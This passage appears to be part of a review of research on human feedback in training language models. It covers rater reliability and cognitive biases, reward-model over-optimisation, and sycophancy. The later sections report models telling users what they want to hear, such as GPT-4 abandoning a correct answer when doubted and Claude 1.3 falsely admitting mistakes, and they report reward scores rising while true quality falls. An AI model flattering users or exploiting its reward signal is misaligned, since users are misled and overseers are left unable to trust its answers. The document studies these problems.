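As models improved, their answers to preference questions became more human-like and their answers to belief questions became more rational. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

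Bini and colleagues found the same division in tasks closer to real finance. When models forecast a series of random numbers, the larger ones were better at judging how long a change would last, while the smaller ones overestimated it, as people do. When models decided how much to invest after seeing a chart of a stock's price, the larger ones were swayed more by its most eye-catching parts, as people are.

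Bini and colleagues conjectured that RLHF is partly responsible for the human-like preferences, because it trains models to match what people prefer, and that more data and computing power account for the accurate beliefs. This is plausible because raters can sometimes check the answer to a belief question, and pretraining text may contain it, but a preference question usually has no single correct answer. A rater who prefers a sure $3,000 to a gamble therefore has no reason to mark down a model that agrees. The rise in the certainty effect from davinci-002 to davinci-003 would fit this account. But Bini and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and newer and larger models differ from their predecessors in size, data and architecture as well as feedback.

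If raters do pass their preferences on to models, those preferences should be hard to remove afterwards. When the researchers told the models to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, their answers to both kinds of question became only modestly more rational.

### Models that reason before they answer

By 2025 most leading developers offered reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards to train these models, so any advantage they have over ordinary models is not evidence that raters make models more rational. Testing them does show whether more deliberation can reduce the biases in tuned models.

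Tak and colleagues found that thinking models can choose rationally, at least between gambles. Their advantage on the four axioms held across model families and sizes. The researchers then studied one thinking model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, in more detail. With thinking turned on, it almost always took a gamble when the average payout was higher than the sure amount, and rarely did otherwise. It weighted probabilities close to their stated values, while people tend to overweight small ones. It also showed little of people's tendency to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

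The model departed from the textbook account of rational choice in some ways. It strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do, and its choices shifted a great deal when the prompt told it to feel an emotion. When the prompt described fear, it refused nearly every gamble, however favourable. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under such prompts, because an agent that always avoids risk can still be coherent. A financial assistant that picked up an anxious tone from a conversation could therefore give poor advice while remaining coherent.

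Kraishan (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. He selected 30 short management scenarios from the Malberg benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. He paired each company's reasoning model with one that answered directly. For OpenAI this was the same model, GPT-5.1, with thinking turned off. He varied the amount of thinking allowed and asked each question ten times in each condition, for a total of 12,350 calls.

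The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 points. To get a bias score, Kraishan divided the change in the average answer between the control and treatment versions by the length of the scale. If an irrelevant number moved the average answer from 6 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, the score would be 0.16. The sign shows whether the answers moved in the same direction as people's answers do. For his main comparison he ignored the sign, so that a model that overcorrected would also count as biased.

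By this measure, the reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, so the study does not show that reasoning makes models worse. But a substantial benefit is unlikely on these scenarios, because the interval allows a reduction of only about 0.01 from typical scores of 0.24 to 0.30.

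More thinking did not help either, but the test was limited. Kraishan asked for up to 8,192 tokens of thinking, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever thinking was on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and used well over 1,000 at every setting. The results therefore don't show what a model would do after very long deliberation.

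Surprisingly, only anchoring followed the human pattern, with an average score of 0.16. Framing effects, where people choose differently depending on whether a question mentions gains or losses, were reversed in every model and averaged −0.34. Loss aversion averaged −0.59, but results varied so much across the five scenarios that this average is not statistically reliable. Kraishan hypothesized that preference tuning might have pushed models past neutral, so that they now overcorrect for human biases, but he did not compare models before and after tuning.

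Telling the model to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring more than extra thinking did. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Zhou and colleagues had found similarly mixed results for earlier reasoning models. On 17 measures from cognitive science, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.77 and GPT-4o 0.68, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.75, slightly below the 0.79 of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The gains came mostly on problems with definite answers. On the abstract card puzzle, o1 scored 1.00 and GPT-4o 0.33. But on a test of the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events, o1 scored 0.00 and GPT-4o 0.50.

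### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences between the tasks. A model can do well on the lily-pad question, a choice between gambles with stated odds or an abstract logic puzzle by calculating. In Kraishan's scenarios there is often nothing to calculate. If a manager must choose what share of a budget to allocate, no calculation gives the right percentage, and a model that thinks for longer can use the extra time to justify a figure close to the anchor.

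The rest comes from the studies' different measures. Suppose a model always picks the option with the higher average payout and chooses at random when the averages are equal. Tak and colleagues would find it fully coherent. In Itzhak and colleagues' certainty test, it would take the chance of $4,000 in both versions and score a perfect 0.

In Bini and colleagues' question about gains and losses, the two options have the same average each time, so the model would choose by coin toss both times. In a quarter of its answers it would take the sure amount both times, which they count as rational. Another quarter would match the human pattern, and the remaining half would count as neither. That half includes the answers that gamble both times, which are as consistent as those that take the sure amount both times.

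Kraishan would probably find the same model strongly biased. He notes that an agent that maximises average payout would show the reversed loss aversion found in his scenarios. If so, he scores as biased the same behaviour that Tak and colleagues treat as rational, and a model that became better at maximising payouts would look worse on his measure and better on theirs.

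## How reliable raters' judgements are

Raters' judgements can be reliable in three senses. They agree if different raters choose the same answer from the same pair. They are stable if a rater would make the same choice a week later or if the question were reworded. They are valid if they measure what the developer wants to know, such as whether an answer is accurate. Raters who share a bias can agree with one another and choose consistently over time but still misjudge accuracy. The most common check, comparing one rater's choices with another's, would not catch this error.

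### How often raters agree

The makers of InstructGPT and of the 2020 summarisation models both published agreement rates:

| Who compared the answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT raters who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Summarisation raters, with each other | 72% |
| Summarisation raters, with the researchers | 73% |
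| Summarisation researchers, with each other | 73% |

Ouyang and colleagues called their agreement rates quite high for such a complex task. Two people choosing between two summaries by coin toss would agree half the time, so 73% is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

How often raters agree depends heavily on the pair they are comparing. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient raters faced the hardest comparisons, and about 85% when the most proficient faced the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries by the same model, and the easiest compared a model's summary with the Reddit poster's own. Agreement among the researchers also ranged from 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the pair. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or some researchers may simply have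 deferred to a colleague.

Some disagreement between raters involves no mistake. In one case, raters compared two summaries of a post about a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The first summary mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The second said only that she would turn into a blubbering baby and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate and the second accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Raters who value coverage more than accuracy will choose differently from those who value accuracy more, however carefully they read.

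The two InstructGPT groups also show that more agreement does not necessarily mean better raters. The second group agreed with each other more, although OpenAI had screened only the first. The second group may have had easier comparisons, since they judged finished models, some of which were much better than others.

### What a majority of three adds

When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

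Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that the researchers always pick it, and that each rater picks it 72% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three would then pick it this often:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%

The observed figure is four points lower. If the researchers make mistakes as often as the raters do, each person picks the better answer with the same probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, which makes p about 0.83. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and would agree with one such researcher 78% of the time.

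A third possibility is that all raters agree on 44% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. Two raters would again agree 72% of the time, but taking the majority of three would add nothing, because the majority of three random choices is just as random as one.

| Assumption | Predicted agreement of a majority of three with the researchers |
|---|---|
| Researchers are always right | 81% |
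| Researchers err as often as raters | 78% |
| Raters and researchers toss coins on 56% of pairs | 72% |
| Observed | 77% |

The observed figure of 77% fits best with raters and researchers making similar numbers of independent mistakes. If so, the researchers' judgements were no better a standard than those of the raters they had hired, and part of the raters' disagreement was noise that more raters could average out. This is uncertain, because similar figures in the study have margins of error of two to four points, and a mixture of easy pairs and pairs on which people chose at random could also produce 77%.

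The calculation also doesn't measure validity. It treats whichever answer both groups lean towards as the better one, so a mistake that everyone tends to make counts as correct. If 85% of raters got the Linda problem wrong, two of them picked at random would agree about 75% of the time, which is as high as the rates for InstructGPT. A majority of three would be wrong 94% of the time, compared with 85% for one person.

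InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those raters agreed with each other (72.6%). If raters' mistakes are independent, as assumed above, that level of agreement implies that each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A reward model that always identified the better answer would then match their choices about 84% of the time, so the rate at which raters agree is not an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy.

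### Whether a rater would choose the same way twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that developers should find out whether raters' choices are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

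- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference is one the rater builds on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the day.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

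The researchers measured how common inconsistency is in two collections of human scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and some scored near-identical exchanges more than once. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was. A person counted as inconsistent if their scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the raters who supplied many of the pairs were much more consistent than the rest. The median rater's rate is probably based on only a few pairs, so the 56% is less reliable.

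Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 cases in which one person had given the very same exchange scores at least 15 points apart:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
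| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the shares are of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. They also sorted the cases largely by subject. They classed a conflict over a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little reason for a preference, and a conflict over Kanye as a constructed preference because people could fairly judge the reply in several ways. Their finding that content strongly predicted the kind of response therefore follows partly from their definitions.

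Random non-attitudes may also do little damage in training. If raters have no real preference between two greetings, their choices will split about evenly and the fitted scores will be nearly equal, which is correct. Errors that lean in one direction are more serious, and the evidence for them comes from PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts there, which 100 people had scored. In three of the pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different wording. For these, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute this difference to wording. But the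 rater could also have known little about reactors and taken the second request for ordinary engineering. With only three equivalent pairs, a single pair that raters found hard to understand would strongly affect the result.

The researchers next split raters at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent raters were more permissive, whereas pure noise should have left the two halves with about the same average. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove that tendency.

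This does not show that the verdicts after filtering were right. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so a consistency filter keeps that rater, which raises the average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire about these traits. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either, because it persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

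Both collections use scores, and Christiano and colleagues found with their video clips that raters are less consistent with scores than with comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably rest on stable preferences. Their case is strongest for questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

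A rater can be consistent and still judge something the developer did not ask about. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical enough to act on. Each will apply their own meaning consistently. When they disagree, a developer may conclude that their values differ, although a clearer instruction might have removed the disagreement.

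OpenAI had a version of this problem when it first tried to train summarisers on human feedback. The raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the resulting models wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. The researchers could not have detected this mismatch from the raters' choices alone. Stiennon and colleagues changed the whole procedure to avoid repeating it.

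Style can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in how assertive and how complex they sounded, then asked raters to mark the mistakes. Raters missed more factual errors when the text was assertive, even though they had been asked to look for mistakes. A majority vote would not help much if most raters are susceptible to the same tone.

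### Who the raters are and how they work

Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

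By 2026 developers were also recruiting specialists through talent brokers. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that hire programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write prompts and grade answers. Applicants sit a video interview with an AI avatar, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) shows, from leaked documents, that people are also paid to read ChatGPT users' real chats to improve OpenAI's models. One reviewer in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's investigation. The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT had earned no more than $2 an hour.

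Higher pay and better credentials do not guarantee that a rater's expertise is relevant to the task. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist named Osborne says he checks AI-generated videos and prompts for clarity and visual errors. He feels he is not using his journalism skills at all.

Conditions have also become harder for some raters. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through one of the brokers. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time limit for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce on the project tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Bianet also reports class-action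 lawsuits over a security breach at Mercor that exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

These labour problems are also likely to cause errors. Raters who lose their pay for running over time can lose it by checking a citation, so a confident answer with a false citation has a better chance of winning. When criteria change from week to week, the reward model is trained on choices made under different rules. Raters who can't get a question answered will each settle on their own interpretation. Horter and colleagues also note that psychologists have found people more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure. Stiennon and colleagues removed most of these pressures by paying an hourly wage and running an open chat room. But neither Bianet nor the workers it interviewed could measure how much the quality of the judgements suffered, so the size of the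 effect is unknown.

### Raters who use AI, choose at random or choose the worst

The clearest report of unreliable work is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. All three said that the rules forbid using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor shared what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They admitted using AI for "a little boost". Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

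Detecting raters' use of AI is mostly guesswork. An internal document tells the people who check raters' work not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Suspicious signs include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a New Scientist report, quotes a worker who said anyone can avoid detection by telling the chatbot to leave out its usual habits. Another said she first used a model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and later put everything through it.

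A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either ignore the answers and choose at random or deliberately choose the worst. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters.

Neither article gives the share of raters who do any of these things, and a few interviews can't supply one. But the three behaviours would affect the training signal differently:

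- A rater who chooses at random adds noise. If one rater in ten did so and the rest agreed with each other 75% of the time, overall agreement would fall to about 70%, so an agreement check might catch it.
- A rater who always chooses the worse answer pushes the scores the wrong way. Each such choice roughly cancels one good one, and a rater like this would stand out if anyone compared their choices with other people's.
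- Raters who paste the pair into the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other. Agreement would rise while the amount of human judgement in the data fell.

The last case is the hardest to find with ordinary quality checks, because it scores well on them. If the chatbot judges well, the labels may even improve, but the developer has paid a person to pass on the opinion of an unknown model. A large share of AI-written demonstrations could also degrade models trained on them. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thinks a full collapse is unlikely in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it.

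### Strain that many raters share

Horter and colleagues look for errors in individual choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' mood and stress could shift many choices at once. They propose that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading accounts of abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

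They assume that a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, so the average probability rises by f × δ. If 20% of comparisons are affected and strain adds 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, and a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. The fitted gap becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning magnifies this small gap. With the penalty strength λ at 0.2, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.2), or about 1.8, so a model that would have given it half the time now gives it about 65% of the time.

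Hiring more raters in the same conditions does not reduce the shift, and it also adds less information than it seems to. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with shared conditions, and the correlation between their choices within a group is 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

All these figures are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people look at violent or abusive material. Little is known about strain among raters who compare chatbot answers, and nobody has shown that strain changed any model.

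Their proposal can be tested, though. If it is right, raters' preference for comforting answers should grow as they see more distressing material, and a model trained on their judgements should become warmer mainly when users are in distress and hardly at all on neutral questions. A general rise in warmth would point to another cause, such as a company that wanted a friendlier product. Testing the raters requires records of what each one saw and when, which only the companies have. Outsiders can test the models, but differences between models have many possible causes.

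### Training, more raters and expert raters

After the mismatch in its first summarisation project, OpenAI trained raters closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. To detect gradual changes in the raters' standards, it included in most batches some comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and summaries by Reddit posters. The share of choices that favoured the model stayed about constant, so the raters' standards probably had not moved much. This check takes little extra work and could reveal the shifts that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. One drawback of training is that raters who learn to agree with the researchers also learn the researchers' tastes.

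Using three raters per comparison improved agreement by five points, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one choice per pair so that they could cover more pairs. This was reasonable if mistakes were mostly random, since a reward model that learns from many similar pairs also averages them out. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Choices raters made with low confidence were still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help.

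This result counts against Ghafouri and colleagues' advice to exclude or downweight non-attitudes, though the two results concern different tasks. Choosing the better summary draws on skills nearly every adult has, so even a weak rater picks it more often than not. On questions about harm, an inconsistent rater may also favour one answer. Before removing anyone, a developer could repeat a few items to find out how consistent the raters are and which answer the inconsistent ones favour.

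Experts help most where mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. A nuclear engineer would have seen that the two reactor prompts were equally dangerous. But experts can still be biased. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that physicians rely too heavily on a first diagnosis, and give the example of a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and discounts signs of heart failure. Expertise also helps little with questions of value. Stiennon and colleagues were the experts on their own task, and they agreed with each other no more often than their raters did.

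Where people disagree because their values differ, a developer can model the disagreement instead of removing it. A reward model can predict a range of scores, or learn separate parameters for each rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in which models that kept individual raters' perspectives did better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority's judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues support such methods for genuine preferences but point out that they do not distinguish a minority view from a non-attitude. If a rater scores greetings at random, a model with parameters for that rater will treat the random scores as a preference.

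### Trusting some choices less than others

Horter and colleagues use the rationality parameter β to weaken individual choices that look biased. Instead of using one β for every comparison, they ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion, D, at which β falls to one-half, and k controls how steeply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 has a β of 0.98, and a choice with a D of 0.9 has a β of 0.02. A choice with a β close to 0 is modelled as a coin toss, so it has almost no effect on the reward model.

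Suppose four raters answer the Linda problem, and three choose the wrong answer, the feminist bank teller. With β fixed at 1, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or 1.1 points. If the language model gives those three raters a D of 0.9 and the fourth a D of 0.1, the fourth rater's vote decides the result, and the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 3.6 points. Because D depends on the answer the rater chose, a rater with statistical training who avoids the error keeps full weight. Lowering β for the whole question would have discarded that rater's choice too.

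Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The larger, with 29 biases, is the Malberg benchmark that Itzhak and Kraishan also used. Each question became a pair with one unbiased answer and one biased answer. No raters took part. The researchers simulated their choices by marking the biased answer as the winner in a set proportion of comparisons, usually three out of four. They then trained a reward model on these choices and a language model, Mistral with 7 billion parameters, on the reward model's scores. The table shows how often the language model gave the unbiased answer to new questions:

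| Biased choices for each unbiased choice | β fixed at 1 | β lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. In the middle column, after training with a 75% majority for the biased answer, the model almost never gave the unbiased one. Fixed values of β below 1 did no better. The training in the right-hand column improved the model without measurably lowering its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the trained model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

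The method's success depends on how accurately the language model detects the bias. Lowering β raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to correct the detector's systematic errors, and chose k and θ by how well they separated biased from unbiased choices. Such known answers aren't available for most real prompts.

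In the simulation, every pair contained exactly one biased answer, and the detector only had to determine whether the rater had fallen for it. Real comparisons are harder because the answers are good and bad for several reasons, so the detector would also have to determine whether any bias was involved. The experiment shows that the method can undo errors of a known kind, but not how many such errors raters make or whether the method would improve a chatbot.

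Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They defend the practice by limiting their method to biases that psychologists have studied for decades. This limit is easy to apply to the Linda problem, where a rule of probability determines the answer, but harder to apply to a rater who knows that a poem is bad and still prefers the kind reply. A detector that called this choice biased would remove a genuine preference from the data.

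## When raters approve of wrong answers

Raters' mistakes do most harm when they favour a particular kind of wrong answer, because training then produces more answers of that kind. An answer is correct if it matches the facts or does what the task requires, and approved if a person accepts it after whatever checking their time and knowledge allow. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes both from the training reward, an automatic approximation of human approval. RLHF raises the training reward directly, but it raises correctness only as far as correctness rises along with approval and the reward.

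High scores from a reward model can be misleading in two ways. The model may give high scores to answers that raters would dislike, which a developer can discover by showing the answers to people. Raters may also like answers that are wrong, and showing those answers to more people of the same kind only confirms the mistake.

### How training enlarges a small tilt

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks how long to take them. One answer corrects the belief and another accepts it. If 56 of 100 raters pick the agreeable answer, perhaps because it seems kinder, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of ln(56/44), or 0.24 points. A preference of this size is realistic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed Anthropic's comparisons and estimated that any single quality of an answer changed its chance of winning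 by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was among the most influential qualities.

Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.24/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result depends on how often the model agreed with such users at the start:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Agreeable answers if the model started at 30% | Agreeable answers if the model started at 2% |
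|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 6.4% |

With a weak penalty, a model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time goes on to agree nearly 60% of the time, although 44% of raters preferred the correction. A model that nearly always corrected the user changes much less. The example leaves out any credit for accuracy, but raters in Anthropic's data also favoured truthful answers. When raters can tell that the correction is true, this can cancel or reverse their preference for agreement.

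*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when the average value of e^(s/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, where s is an answer's score. If training changes the model only slightly, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough. Only raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between these averages.

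When training is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5%, which are eloquent, score 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so with λ at 1, a model that started at an even split agrees slightly less often, 49% of the time. With stronger training, it agrees 75% of the time at a λ of 0.5 and almost always at 0.2. A developer who checks only typical answers would miss the few high-scoring ones that cause this.

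Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find an agreeing answer more supportive without sharing the user's false belief, or may share that belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the preference for agreement should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and hiring separate raters should reduce it. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

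The same arithmetic applies to any quality that raters reward slightly more than it deserves. Confidence is one, since raters miss more factual errors in assertive text. Length is another. If a reward model learns from answers of 50 to 300 words that longer ones win slightly more often, it may still reward extra length at 1,000 words, a length no rater has judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop quality from falling after too much optimisation, and may have made the fall worse.

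### Scores that rise while quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues had seen this fall, known as over-optimisation, in their summaries of Reddit posts. Measuring it precisely with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and used the gold model to check the results.

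The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d, the distance from the starting model, is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). If the formula holds that far, quality therefore peaks at about 37% of the distance at which training has undone all the gain. Nothing in the smaller model's score marks the peak.

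The researchers found the same rise and fall with best-of-N selection, in which a program draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only acted like stopping training earlier, and did not raise the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend heavily on their settings.

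Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise, selecting for high scores also favors answers whose noise happened to raise them. When quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real. If the noise were well-behaved, though, true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Because the gold score fell, either some errors were unusually extreme or the smaller models were wrong in systematic ways that training exploited.

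The gold model imitates InstructGPT's raters, and its judgments are always consistent. The experiment therefore measures how far a learned score can drift from approval, not whether approval matches correctness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not fit an explicit law for it, so developers cannot use their formula to determine how far a model can safely move with a given dataset.

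### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate, is the best-studied way a model can win approval without being correct. In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez tested for it by having a simulated user describe their views, for instance on politics or philosophy, and then ask a multiple-choice question. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of the findings, larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

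Users rarely introduce themselves this way, so Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. The assistants praised arguments, poems and mathematical solutions more when the user claimed to like them. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user doubted the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Assistants that could identify John Donne as a poem's author often still analysed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user said she wrote it.

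All five models had learned from human feedback, but that does not prove feedback was the cause. To see what raters had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for helpfulness. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 qualities, and a statistical model used these marks to predict which answer the crowdworkers chose. It was right on 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors.

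They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each prompt, five crowdworkers without internet access compared an answer that explained the error with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because they were not the users who held these beliefs. The researchers had chosen each persuasive falsehood as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how convincing a false answer can be rather than how a typical chatbot behaves. The reward model behind Claude 2 did worse than the crowdworkers, scoring the falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time, and above a full explanation 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

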